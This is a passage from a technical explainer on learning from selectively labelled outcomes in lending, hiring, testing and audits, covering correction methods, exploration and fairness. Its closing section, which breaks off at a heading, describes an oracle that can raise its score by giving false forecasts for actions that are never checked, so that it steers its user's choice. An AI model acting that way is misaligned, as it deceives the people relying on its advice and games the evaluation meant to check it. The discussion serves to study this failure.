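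This also extrapolates to full acceptance, as Arnold and colleagues did with New York judges, but it follows a curve that comes from the normal distribution. A straight line through the same two points would give $10 instead of $30. With only two branches, the bank cannot tell which shape is right.

W must meet the exclusion restriction. A budget cut would violate it if a local recession caused the cut and also made borrowers default. An applicant's own characteristics seldom include a suitable W, because lenders have little reason to base decisions on something unrelated to repayment.

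Without W, an analyst can still fit the model, but only the assumed shape of the curve separates the effect of selection from the effect of X. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) describes the model as only weakly identified in this case, meaning very different parameter values can fit the data almost equally well.

The correction applied to the German bank's data needs the reverse, a predictor of repayment that plays no part in acceptance. Statisticians call this a shadow variable. Bücker found none in that bank's scorecard, and shows that even a valid one may help little if it predicts repayment only weakly, because the confidence set for the quantity being estimated widens without limit as the variable's predictive power approaches zero.

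The Heckman model's test results depend on how much human judgement went into the decisions. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, it performed very badly when a score made every decision, but it did better than their own method once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions for reasons missing from the data. On the Monedo data, a standard version for yes-or-no outcomes had an AUROC of 0.744, well below the 0.798 obtained by ignoring refused applicants. A version using a more flexible model of repayment reached 0.803. A lender with automated approvals therefore has little to gain from the method and could get much worse predictions by using it.

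### Labels from consistent expert refusals

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives a procedure for using experts' shared refusals in place of the missing outcomes:

1. Train a model to predict the human decision. Every case has a decision, so no labels are missing at this stage.
2. Find the cases with a predicted acceptance probability below a small limit, such as 5%.
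3. Give those cases the outcome that the experts presumably expected.
4. Train the outcome model on these cases together with the observed ones, using inverse-probability weights if necessary.

In the running example, the lender refuses everyone in band B, so this procedure labels all 500 as defaulters. The estimated repayment rate is 45%, the bottom of the possible range, while the true rate is 75%. The lender may have refused band B because a 40% default rate would lose money, without believing that every applicant would default. The procedure suits cases where the experts refuse only when they are nearly certain of the outcome.

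It also cannot identify the 40 defendants who had threatened a witness if their files omit the threats. Their files then resemble those of people whom judges often release, so their predicted release probability is not close to zero.

The researchers tested the procedure on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 47,305 children, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed a child from home within two years. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and outcomes were available only for those. The extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because the first model predicted a refusal with high confidence in only a few cases.

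The researchers then altered the data so that call workers screened out many more cases and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated cases now made serious errors on the others, and these errors were visible only when the test set included the inferred labels. This shows that the procedure can recover expert knowledge when the experts are right, but it doesn't test whether they are, because the altered data made them right by design.

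Usually only one person decides each case, so the records contain no direct evidence of agreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that estimates how strongly each expert's past decisions influence a prediction of the human decision. If a prediction is confident and doesn't depend on only one or two people, the method treats the experts as consistent.

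De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred labels across demographic groups to help detect shared prejudice. A large gap would be a reason for caution, although it could also reflect a real difference in risk.

### Using known disease rates

In medicine, researchers may have a reliable estimate of how common a disease is in the whole population. The lending equivalent would be knowing that 75% of all applicants would repay. If 450 of the 500 people in band A repay, another 300 repayers must be in band B, a rate of 60%. The outside estimate lets us calculate the average for band B, but not which of its applicants would repay.

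Balachandar and colleagues use this idea to estimate individual risk. In their model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features and an unrecorded factor, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with risk, but may also depend directly on some features, as when a screening programme invites people over a certain age. The Heckman model is a special case. The researchers add two constraints:

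- The prevalence constraint makes the average risk across tested and untested patients match a known disease rate.
- The expertise constraint says that certain features affect testing only through risk. For example, a doctor might test tall patients more often only if they are more likely to have the disease.

The team applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. About half had a mammogram during a ten-year period, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of them. The team set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among untested women.

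They checked the predictions on untested women who later attended a follow-up visit. Of the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUROC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to those of established breast cancer risk models. Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimated risk eventually fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence.

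This is better evidence than most methods for filling in outcomes have, but the women who returned may differ from those who didn't. The 2% figure is also uncertain because it comes from cancer statistics, which count diagnosed cases. It could be too low if many young women with cancer go untested.

### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions enough to fill in the outcomes can still narrow the range with a weaker one. A sensitivity parameter limits how far hidden cases may differ from observed cases with the same recorded features.

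Mansouri uses a parameter called Γ (gamma), which limits the difference in odds. If a share p of the accepted applicants with certain features repaid, the share among refused applicants with those features must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

With Γ = 1, the share who would repay is the same among refused applicants as among accepted ones, which is the assumption behind reweighting. With Γ = 2, the odds of repayment among refused applicants can be anywhere from half to twice the odds among accepted ones.

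In the original example, the lender accepted 90% of band A and 20% of band B. In band B, 60% of borrowers repaid, so with Γ = 2 the repayment rate among refused applicants there could be anywhere from 43% to 75%. In band A, the range is 82% to 95%. Adding the 465 observed repayments gives an overall repayment rate between 68% and 81%.

The range is sure to include the true rate only if Γ is large enough. In the loan officer example, setting Γ to 2 gives a range of 79% to 89%, which misses the true rate of 75%. The officer chose so well that accepted applicants in band B had odds of repayment 3.3 times those of refused ones, so the lender would need a Γ of at least 3.3 to be sure of including the true rate.

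Randomly accepted applicants can help a lender choose Γ. Default rates at Monedo imply that the applicants it would normally refuse had more than three times the odds of default of its ordinary borrowers. The ratio would probably be smaller among people with the same recorded features, but it suggests that a lender would need a strong justification for setting Γ to 1.1.

A lender can also start with a conclusion and find the value of Γ at which it stops holding. In the original example, the claim that at least 70% of applicants would repay holds until Γ reaches about 1.6. The lender can then judge whether unrecorded reasons could plausibly make that much difference, which may be easier than choosing a single value of Γ in advance.

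Γ doesn't help if the lender has never accepted anyone from band B, because there are no observed odds to start from. Mansouri had this problem with Lending Club's 2012 data, where 180,903 of 390,644 applications had credit scores below 660 and none of these became loans. Mansouri had to predict repayment for these applicants from a model of the funded loans before applying Γ, so the resulting range also depends on that extrapolation.

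### Ranking models when outcomes are missing

Two models can have overlapping accuracy ranges even when one is certainly better. Suppose the lender accepts all 500 people in band A and none of the 500 in band B. Two models make the same predictions for band B, but one is right about 450 people in band A and the other about 425. The first model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, and the second's from 42.5% to 92.5%. The first is still 2.5 points better whatever the outcomes in band B, because both models are right or wrong about the same people there.

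The only hidden cases that can affect the ranking are those on which the models disagree. Suppose a lender's current model makes 150 errors on observed cases, a rival makes 60, and they disagree on 50 hidden cases. At worst for the rival, the current model is right on all 50. The rival then has 110 errors on these cases to the current model's 150, so it makes at least 40 fewer errors whatever the hidden outcomes are.

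*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this reasoning to accuracy and fairness across two groups. It compares decision rules on each group's error rate and on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. Missing outcomes don't affect the gap, which depends only on whom a rule would accept.

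The paper's test assumes that every missing outcome agrees with the current rule's decision, which is the most favourable case for that rule, and looks for a rival that still does better. If one exists, the paper constructs a single rule that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. It also calculates the largest improvement that any such rule can guarantee for both groups. If no rival passes the test, the current rule may be on the frontier, but the data cannot confirm it.

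This could matter in discrimination cases. Under US employment law, an employer may have to give up a selection procedure that serves a business need if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve it. The paper's test could show that a better rule exists without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. However, it requires some observed successes and some observed failures for every kind of case, so it would not apply where a lender accepts nobody from band B. The October 2026 draft does not apply the test to real data.

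### Tail risk and which outcomes to buy

A model with a good average score may still be badly wrong about a small group. Mansouri studies the average loss among the worst-predicted cases, such as the worst 5%, which is called conditional value-at-risk. Refused applicants can make up much of that 5%, so leaving them out can be especially misleading.

For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can calculate the loss under each possible outcome without knowing which is true. If a model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repayment, the squared error is 0.01 if they repay and 0.81 if they default. The analyst finds the upper limit on tail risk by assigning the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and the lower limit by assigning it the lowest. A model is certain to meet a risk standard if its upper limit does, after an allowance for sampling error.

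Larger samples remove only part of the uncertainty. In a simulation, increasing the sample from 1,000 cases to 100,000 reduced the average width of the reported range from 0.61 to 0.15, but the part of that width caused by missing outcomes stayed at about 0.09.

Mansouri also works out which missing outcomes would narrow the range most for a given budget. At a fixed loss threshold, the value of learning a hidden outcome is proportional to

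(width of its possible probability range) × (difference in excess loss between the two answers) / (cost of finding out).

Excess loss is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold. The analyst buys outcomes in order of excess loss until the money runs out.

The rule can favour cases that seem fairly predictable. Suppose the threshold is zero, and a model gives one applicant a 50% chance of repayment. The squared error is 0.25 whether or not the applicant repays, so observing the outcome has no value for this purpose. For another applicant, the model predicts a 90% chance, and Γ allows a true chance between 67% and 89%. The value before dividing by cost is 0.22 × 0.80, or about 0.18.

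Mansouri tested the rule on real loans with known repayment, after hiding about 55% of the outcomes. Revealing 16% of the hidden outcomes in the rule's order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed threshold, compared with 16% for revealing them at random.

A model can have a narrow range and still predict poorly. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance always has a squared error of 0.25, so its tail risk is known exactly, even though it cannot tell applicants apart. The rule assumes that the outcomes already exist, so it does not cover repayment of loans that nobody made.

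### Choosing between a number and a range

Lenders often need a single number, for example to set an interest rate or decide how much money to hold against losses. A rough estimate may also be much better than ignoring refused applicants. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model's default rate appeared to be 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants but was about 21%. Filling in refused applicants' outcomes reduced the estimate's typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, and was still better than ignoring those applicants even when the probabilities used to fill in the outcomes were badly wrong.

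But an error of 9 points could ruin a lender that relied on the estimate. The usual confidence interval would not reflect this error, because it accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the assumption is false. Anyone who reports a filled-in figure should therefore state what they assumed about refused applicants and how the figure changes under other plausible assumptions.

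A range shows this uncertainty but may leave a decision unresolved. In Mansouri's loan experiment, an analysis that assumed hidden and observed outcomes were alike ranked the models in all 120 comparisons but got 16 wrong. When the analysis used the correct Γ of 3 for the worst 5% of losses, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. That reliability depended on choosing a suitable Γ, since ranges calculated with a Γ below 2 never contained the true risk before allowing for sampling error.

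A lender can often tell from the decision whether it needs a single estimate of the repayment rate or only a range. Suppose it is considering loans to band B and believes that between 40% and 80% would repay. If it needs 85% to break even, it would lose money anywhere in that range, so a more precise estimate would not change its decision to refuse. If it needs 70%, the loans could make a profit or a loss. It would refuse band B if its best guess were 60% and accept if it were 75%, but it has no repayment data to favour either guess.

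## Keeping outcomes arriving after deployment

A lender that refuses everyone in band B can put bounds on the outcomes missing from its records, but next year it will still have no repayment data from band B. The direct way to get that data is to make loans in band B. Exploration means sometimes making a decision that looks worse now because it reveals an outcome. A lender that never explores can stay wrong about a group for as long as it uses the model.

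### How a mistaken refusal lasts

Suppose a lender gains 20 on each loan a borrower repays and loses 60 on each default. It breaks even at a repayment rate of 75%, because 0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60. A new group of applicants arrives, and 80% of them would repay. Lending to them would earn an average of 4 per applicant (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60), but the lender doesn't know this. It makes ten loans and plans to stop if six or fewer borrowers repay.

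There is a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten repay. The lender then leaves the market, and its records for the group end at ten loans, so retraining the model a year later gives the same answer. If 1,000 people from the group apply each year, the lender annually forgoes 4,000 and turns away 800 people who would have repaid. Seven repayments out of ten is also below the break-even rate, and if the lender stopped there too, the chance of this mistake would be 32%.

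The opposite mistake, continuing to lend to a group that loses money, corrects itself because every further loan adds an outcome. Suppose only 70% of the group would repay, so the average loan loses 4. There is a 65% chance that at least seven of the first ten borrowers repay and the lender carries on. After 200 more loans, the lender has lost about 800, and there is a better than 90% chance that the repayment rate on those loans is below 75%.

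Mistaken acceptances therefore tend to disappear, and the mistakes that accumulate are refusals. Waiting longer before judging a group makes mistaken refusals much rarer. If the lender made 50 loans and stopped only if 30 or fewer borrowers repaid, which is the same 60% standard, it would abandon the good group about one time in a thousand.

### Retraining on accepted cases

A model can lock in an error this way without anyone deciding to abandon a group. This happens in a small example from Valdrighi and colleagues even though every applicant would repay.

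Each applicant has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where the slope θ can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%.

If the lender saw every outcome, its average training loss would be

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This rises with θ, so retraining would set θ to 0 and the lender would accept everyone. But when θ is positive, the lender accepts only people with x = 1. Its loss on those borrowers is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so one round of retraining raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model then gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying.

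The paper belongs to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the population. By a standard result in that field, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough. Here the population does not react at all, yet retraining ends as far from the full-data answer as the range of θ allows.

The example is a worst case built for a proof. Its model is too simple to represent the fact that everyone repays, and a more flexible model might do better. The example shows that retraining has no general guarantee under selective labels, but not how often real lenders make errors this severe.

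### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data. The lender uses real outcomes for accepted applicants. For each refused applicant, it sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment and scores the model as if the less favourable limit were true. Only the two limits need checking, because the expected loss changes linearly between them. To keep the calculation smooth, the method replaces the larger of the two losses with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is always slightly higher.

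In the small example, a lender that knew nothing about the refused applicants would use limits of 0 and 1. Worst-case retraining would then give a slope of about 0.1 instead of B, and would predict a 47% chance of repayment for the refused group. The model would have predicted 50% if it had seen every outcome, so the error is now small. But 47% is below the cut-off, so the lender still refuses these applicants and gets no new outcomes from them.

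Narrower limits bring the model closer to the one that full data would give. The paper narrows the limits by assuming that repayment rates change gradually between similar applicants. For example, if the rate can change by at most one percentage point for each point of credit score, and 80% of accepted applicants with a score of 600 repay, the rate at 590 must be between 70% and 90%.

The paper also bounds the remaining error. For a logistic model, the distance between the parameters after one round of worst-case retraining and those from full data is at most

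(R/γ) × E[(1 − O) × (u − l)].

u and l are the limits, R is the largest possible size of an applicant's features, and γ measures the curvature of the loss. The expectation is the share of applicants refused multiplied by the average width of their limits. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants and the average width is 0.2, the expectation is 0.06.

The model's long-run distance from the stable full-data model is at most κ/(1 − η), where κ is the largest one-round gap and η is the largest share of the difference between two models that can remain after a round of retraining on full data. If η is 0.5, the long-run distance is at most twice κ. The bound holds only if η is below 1, and it does not prove that the model stops changing.

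Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Applicants' scores moved up or down after each decision. Worst-case retraining ended closest to the stable full-data model of the methods compared. Training only on accepted applicants did worse, and adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds barely helped. A doubly robust correction diverged, as expected, since the hard cut-off gave refused applicants no chance of acceptance.

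These results assumed that the lender knew how quickly repayment rates could change between similar applicants. The lender cannot learn this from its own accepted loans, because repayment rates could change faster below the cut-off. The team therefore also estimated this rate of change from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true 0.15, which made the limits wider than necessary but safe. The model's final loss rose by only 0.001, although its distance from the full-data model grew from 0.21 to 0.36. Even a method designed for hard cut-offs needed some exploration or outside knowledge to set its limits.

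### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a new bank that needs at least 70% of its borrowers to repay. At first the bank lends only to people above a cautious credit score cut-off. It then fits a logistic regression to the results and lends to anyone with a predicted repayment chance above 70%. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the new rule was almost useless, and more data did not help. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

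Starting with a low cut-off only partly solves the problem, because any hard cut-off always refuses some kinds of applicant. This does no harm if lending to all of them would lose money, but the bank cannot tell from its records whether it would.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lending cut-off that starts too strict can stay too strict through every later update. The proof covers learning methods that change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If everyone above the cut-off repays, the model makes no errors on accepted applicants, so retraining never extends lending to anyone below it. Real loan data include defaults, and a model fitted to them can move its cut-off in either direction, so a real bank may correct a cut-off that is too strict but cannot count on doing so.

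The alternative is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, which is the overlap condition that reweighting needs. Deciding every application by coin flip would satisfy it, but Kilbertus and colleagues call this unacceptably costly or unethical. A bank could instead accept everyone above its cut-off and one in 20 people below it at random, then reduce that share as it learns. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can come as close as desired to the best possible rule.

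### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call learning from this one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem from Helmbold and co-authors, in which a learner in a packing plant tries to recognise bad apples by sight. The learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only if it tastes the apple instead of discarding it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. The same problem arises with spam filters, because people rarely check the mail that gets filtered out, and with monitors that block an AI system's actions before anyone can see their effects.

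The difficulty depends on what the learner might be missing. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares two simple cases. If only one kind of apple is bad, the learner can taste everything and will make a single mistake before it knows the bad kind. If only one kind is good, the learner has to taste some apples that are probably rotten, because it would never find the good kind by discarding everything.

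Suppose 10,000 apples will arrive, and the learner tastes each one with probability p until it finds the good kind. It wastes at most 10,000p tastings on bad apples and discards about 1/p good apples before it tastes one. The total, 10,000p + 1/p, is smallest when p is 1%, which gives at most about 100 mistakes of each type. For T apples, the best p is 1/√T and the total is 2√T.

Helmbold and co-authors proved a general bound of the same form. If a learner that sees every outcome makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong refusals, a learner with one-sided feedback can keep its expected mistakes over T decisions to at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋). Only the term for wrong refusals grows with T, which matches the lender's experience of seeing the outcomes of wrong acceptances and correcting for them.

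Raman and colleagues show that, if some rule in the learner's set classifies every case correctly, the expected number of mistakes over T cases must stay constant, grow with √T, or grow with T. Growth with √T never occurs with full feedback, so it results from seeing outcomes for only one of the two decisions. The effect is modest, since √T mistakes are 1% of 10,000 cases and 0.1% of a million.

A lender's two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a default costs 60 and rejecting someone who would have repaid costs 20, the best p for 10,000 applicants falls from 1% to about 0.6%. Repayment also depends partly on luck, so one loan is not conclusive in the way one bite is, and the lender needs a sample from each group.

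Exploration doesn't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner can learn a set of rules without randomness whenever it could learn them with full feedback, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses the order of its cases. Random choice still has a practical advantage, because the lender knows the exact acceptance probabilities and can use them as weights.

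### Choosing where and how much to explore

The cost of exploration depends on how far a group's actual repayment rate is below the break-even rate. The figures below are for the lender that gains 20 or loses 60.

| True repayment rate | Average result per loan | Result of 50 loans |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +4 | +200 |
| 70% | −4 | −200 |
| 60% | −12 | −600 |
| 40% | −28 | −1,400 |

The benefit of lending to learn a group's repayment rate depends on how many applicants are still to come. Suppose a lender thought a new group's true rate was equally likely to be 80% or 60%, and six of the first ten borrowers repaid. The chance that the rate is 80% is now 26%. Fifty more loans would earn the lender 200 if the rate is 80% and lose 600 if it is 60%, an average loss of about 390. If those loans revealed the true rate, the lender would continue only if it was 80%, earning 4 from each later applicant.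 That gives an average gain of about 1 per later applicant, so the fifty loans would pay for themselves after roughly 380 more applicants. A lender that expected only 100 should stop, even though the group may be worth lending to.

Wei works out the best lending policy for a single group of applicants who all look alike. If the lender values future income a little less than present income, it should accept applicants at first even when their estimated repayment rate is somewhat below break-even, and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. It may eventually stop lending to the group for good. If the lender cares only about its average result over an unlimited future, it should always leave the group some chance of acceptance. A lender that values future income less can therefore reasonably risk permanently refusing a group that would have been profitable, though Wei's calculation leaves out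 the harm to the people refused.

When there are many groups, a common approach is to rank cases by an optimistic estimate, called an upper confidence bound. If one group has an estimated repayment rate of 70%, give or take 3 points, and another has 65%, give or take 15, the optimistic estimates are 73% and 80%. The lender explores the second group because it is the only one whose true rate could plausibly be above 75%. A group at 40%, give or take 5, gets no loans because no likely result would change the decision.

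The lender should choose applicants at random within the group it explores, so that a loan officer's impressions don't distort the result. If its applicants change over time, it should also keep exploring at a low rate, because a result from three years ago may no longer hold. The √T calculation assumes applicants don't change.

### Border tests in Greece

Greece used exploration nationwide in the summer of 2020, when it had far fewer COVID-19 tests than arriving travellers. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes a system called Eva that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. In August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 travel forms a day, and border staff tested about 17% of arriving households.

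Eva grouped travellers by country and sometimes region, and estimated each group's infection rate daily from recent test results. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so many estimates were very uncertain. Eva gave most tests to groups with high estimated rates and some to groups whose rates were uncertain but might be high. Without these exploratory tests, Eva would have run out of recent results for many moderate-rate groups within days, and could have missed an outbreak among them. It also discarded results more than 16 days old, so it needed new tests to maintain its estimates.

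Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in the peak season as random testing would have. In October, when fewer people arrived and staff could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36. Targeting by each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have found 69% to 80% as many as Eva in the peak season. Those published figures were almost useless for identifying which countries' travellers posed a high risk, so Greece could not have used them in place of its own tests.

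Greece did not run the alternatives, so the comparisons rely on inverse-probability weighting. They measure the value of the whole system, not of exploration alone. Isolating the value of exploration would require a comparison with a version of Eva that always tested the groups with the highest estimated rates, which the paper does not report. Its case for exploration rests on the argument about unnoticed outbreaks, which is persuasive when infection rates can rise within days.

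### Interviews as exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied how a Fortune 500 company chose applicants for first-round interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company learns whether it would hire someone only if it interviews them. The paper compared the company's recruiters with two models. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and the other used an upper confidence bound, which favours applicants whose chance of being hired is more uncertain.

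| Who chooses | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model using the highest prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model using the upper confidence bound | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models chose people whom the company was much more likely to hire. The exploring model's choices were 5 percentage points less likely to be hired than the other model's, but it selected almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. It had no diversity target. It selected more of these applicants because they were rarer in the training data, which made its predictions for them less certain.

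Li and colleagues ran the models on past applications, so the models never chose real interviewees, and the researchers could update them only with applicants whom the company had interviewed. The researchers estimated the hiring rates in the table by reweighting, which assumes that recruiters did not select people for unrecorded reasons. They had a good way to check this assumption because the company randomly assigned applications to screeners who differed in strictness. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient screeners, which suggests that recruiters had no useful private information.

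The model that explored had a slightly lower hiring rate than the model that never explored on purpose, but its rate was still far higher than under current practice. An applicant counts as hired only if the company makes an offer and the applicant accepts, so a model could learn the interviewers' preferences along with the applicants' ability. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotions for only a small subset of workers. In that subset, the models' scores fitted later performance better than a model of the recruiters' choices did.

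### Random tax audits

A tax authority learns how much someone underreported only if it audits them. If it audits only suspicious returns, it will overestimate cheating overall and may never discover a new method that makes returns look ordinary. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore audits a random sample of returns within categories such as self-employment. It uses the results to estimate part of the tax gap, which is the tax that people do not pay voluntarily and on time. The gap was roughly 15% of the tax owed in 2014–2016.

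Random audits raise less money than targeted ones and take up the time of many honest people. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) used detailed IRS audit records to test whether one algorithm could select both kinds of audit. It found that combining them could raise revenue more efficiently while keeping the estimate of the tax gap accurate. The approaches that focused more on revenue also audited fewer people who owed nothing extra, so better targeting can reduce the burden on honest taxpayers.

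The supply of outcomes can shrink for reasons unrelated to any model. The IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 335,000 in 2024, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service figures reported by Money. These figures cover all types of audits, and random audits may not have fallen by the same proportion. But The Washington Times (2026) reports a GAO warning that fewer audits leave the IRS with less data to train its AI models.

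### Who bears the cost

Exploration uses some people to gather information that mainly benefits others. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money, and the borrower may lose savings and future credit. About 1,300 of the people Monedo accepted at random defaulted. Travellers Eva selected had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours while waiting for results, and nearly all of them were healthy. Medical tests such as cardiac catheterization also carry physical risk.

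Refusing to explore also harms people. In the earlier example, 800 people a year who would repay get no loan because of ten early results. The lender hears complaints from borrowers in difficulty, but it cannot identify the good applicants it wrongly refused. The objection is therefore a reason to compare the two harms and make exploration less harmful, but it cannot by itself justify never exploring.

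There are several ways to reduce the cost, each of which also changes what the lender or hospital learns.

- **Cap the losses.** A lender can offer a loan of $1,000 instead of $10,000 and set a yearly limit on exploratory losses. But someone who repays $1,000 might not manage $10,000.
- **Explore near the cut-off.** Lending to people with a 73% chance of repayment loses an average of 1.6 per loan, compared with 28 at 40%. This can correct a cut-off that is slightly too strict, but it takes many steps to reach a group that the lender has misjudged badly.
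- **Ask for volunteers.** People who understand the risk can agree to an extra test or a trial loan. They may differ from those who decline, so their results need not represent the whole group.
- **Use cheaper tests.** A less invasive test can reveal a hidden disease at a lower cost to the patient. Greece pooled samples in groups of five to stretch its laboratory capacity. Errors in the cheaper test then enter the labels.

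None of these measures works well when the harm falls on someone outside the decision. A lender can absorb its own losses and forgive the debt of a borrower it approved only to observe the outcome, but a court that releases a dangerous defendant cannot compensate the victim in advance or ask for their consent. Differences between judges are a better source of outcomes in court, because they only involve releases that a judge already thought were justified. Deliberate exploration is much easier to justify in lending, hiring and low-risk testing.

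### Fairness over several rounds

A lender that checks fairness only among its borrowers can lock in unequal treatment along with its errors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* studies a lender that predicts the missing outcomes of refused applicants and then compares two groups. If the measure is each group's overall repayment rate, then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among those refused. Suppose the two groups would repay equally often. The lender refuses 60% of group 1 and overestimates their repayment by 10 points, and it refuses 20% of group 0 and overestimates theirs by 5. The measured gap is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so group 1 appears 5 points more likely to repay.

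An algorithm designed to close the measured gap can do so by changing whom it refuses until the prediction errors offset a real difference. The gap then disappears from the lender's reports but persists among applicants. The paper proves that the true gap is within a chosen tolerance if the measured gap and the error term are each within half that tolerance.

The lender cannot observe ε for people it refuses, so the paper estimates a limit on it from earlier rounds. The limit depends on the chance that at least one past decision rule would have accepted a given kind of applicant. If each of ten rules accepted that kind 5% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a little exploration in every round adds up. The paper's algorithm rewards decisions that narrow this limit. In partly simulated settings, it reached fairness comparable to that of an algorithm that saw every outcome.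 As in Valdrighi and colleagues' lending market, the simulation determined how people responded to decisions, and real applicants may respond differently.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are put on the market or into service. The Act describes these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of them as far as possible, and address any that occur with appropriate mitigation measures. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

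This rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay it until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The article's wording fits selective labels imperfectly because it refers to outputs that influence inputs, whereas a refusal keeps an outcome out of the next training set. A regulator could reasonably treat a missing outcome as an influence on the data, but the wording leaves this unclear. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if staff retrain it every few months and approve each version. The article does not require exploration, so a provider might try to comply through worst-case retraining or regular audits of refused cases instead.

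### Warning signs

A rising success rate among accepted cases is weak evidence that a model is improving. Suppose a lender has 900 borrowers who repay at 90% and 100 from the new group who repay at 80%. If it stops lending to the new group, its repayment rate rises from 89% to 90%, but it loses the 400 it would have earned from that group. The lender should therefore track the number of outcomes it observes as well as the repayment rate.

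For each group of applicants, the lender can record the number of outcomes from the past year and the date of the latest one. A group that keeps applying but has produced no outcome for a year needs attention, especially if the model's predictions for it have become more confident. The lender can also compare each new version of the model with the last and count how many groups it has started accepting and how many it has stopped accepting. If several versions in a row drop groups and none of those groups are accepted again, the model may be repeating the mistake of the lender that stopped after ten loans.

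The exploratory cases provide the most direct check on the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of a refused group would repay, the lender accepts 50 of them at random, and 40 repay. If the prediction were right, the chance of 40 or more repaying would be about 0.2%, so the lender has strong evidence that it should reconsider the group.

The organization also needs to check that people selected for exploration actually receive the loan or test. Loan officers may turn down the applicants who look worst to them, which can make the group look safer than it is, and hospital staff may skip an extra test on a busy night. Comparing the list of people selected with the list of those who received a loan or test will show how many were left out.

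## Scoring an oracle only on the action its advice leads to

The lender that stopped lending to a group after ten loans made an honest mistake and lost money. In a similar situation, an oracle can gain from misleading its user. Suppose a decision-maker asks an oracle how likely each of several actions is to succeed, takes the action with the best forecast, and scores the oracle on the result. Only the forecast for that action can be checked against an outcome. A false forecast for another action doesn't lower the oracle's score, but it can change which action the decision-maker takes and therefore which forecast is scored.

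An oracle in this position breaks the observation condition but not the outcome condition, because no forecast can change an action's chance of success. Asking for a separate forecast for each action still doesn't guarantee that correct forecasts are rewarded. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to reward correct forecasts even when the forecast has no effect on the quantity it describes.

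### A false forecast that earns a better score

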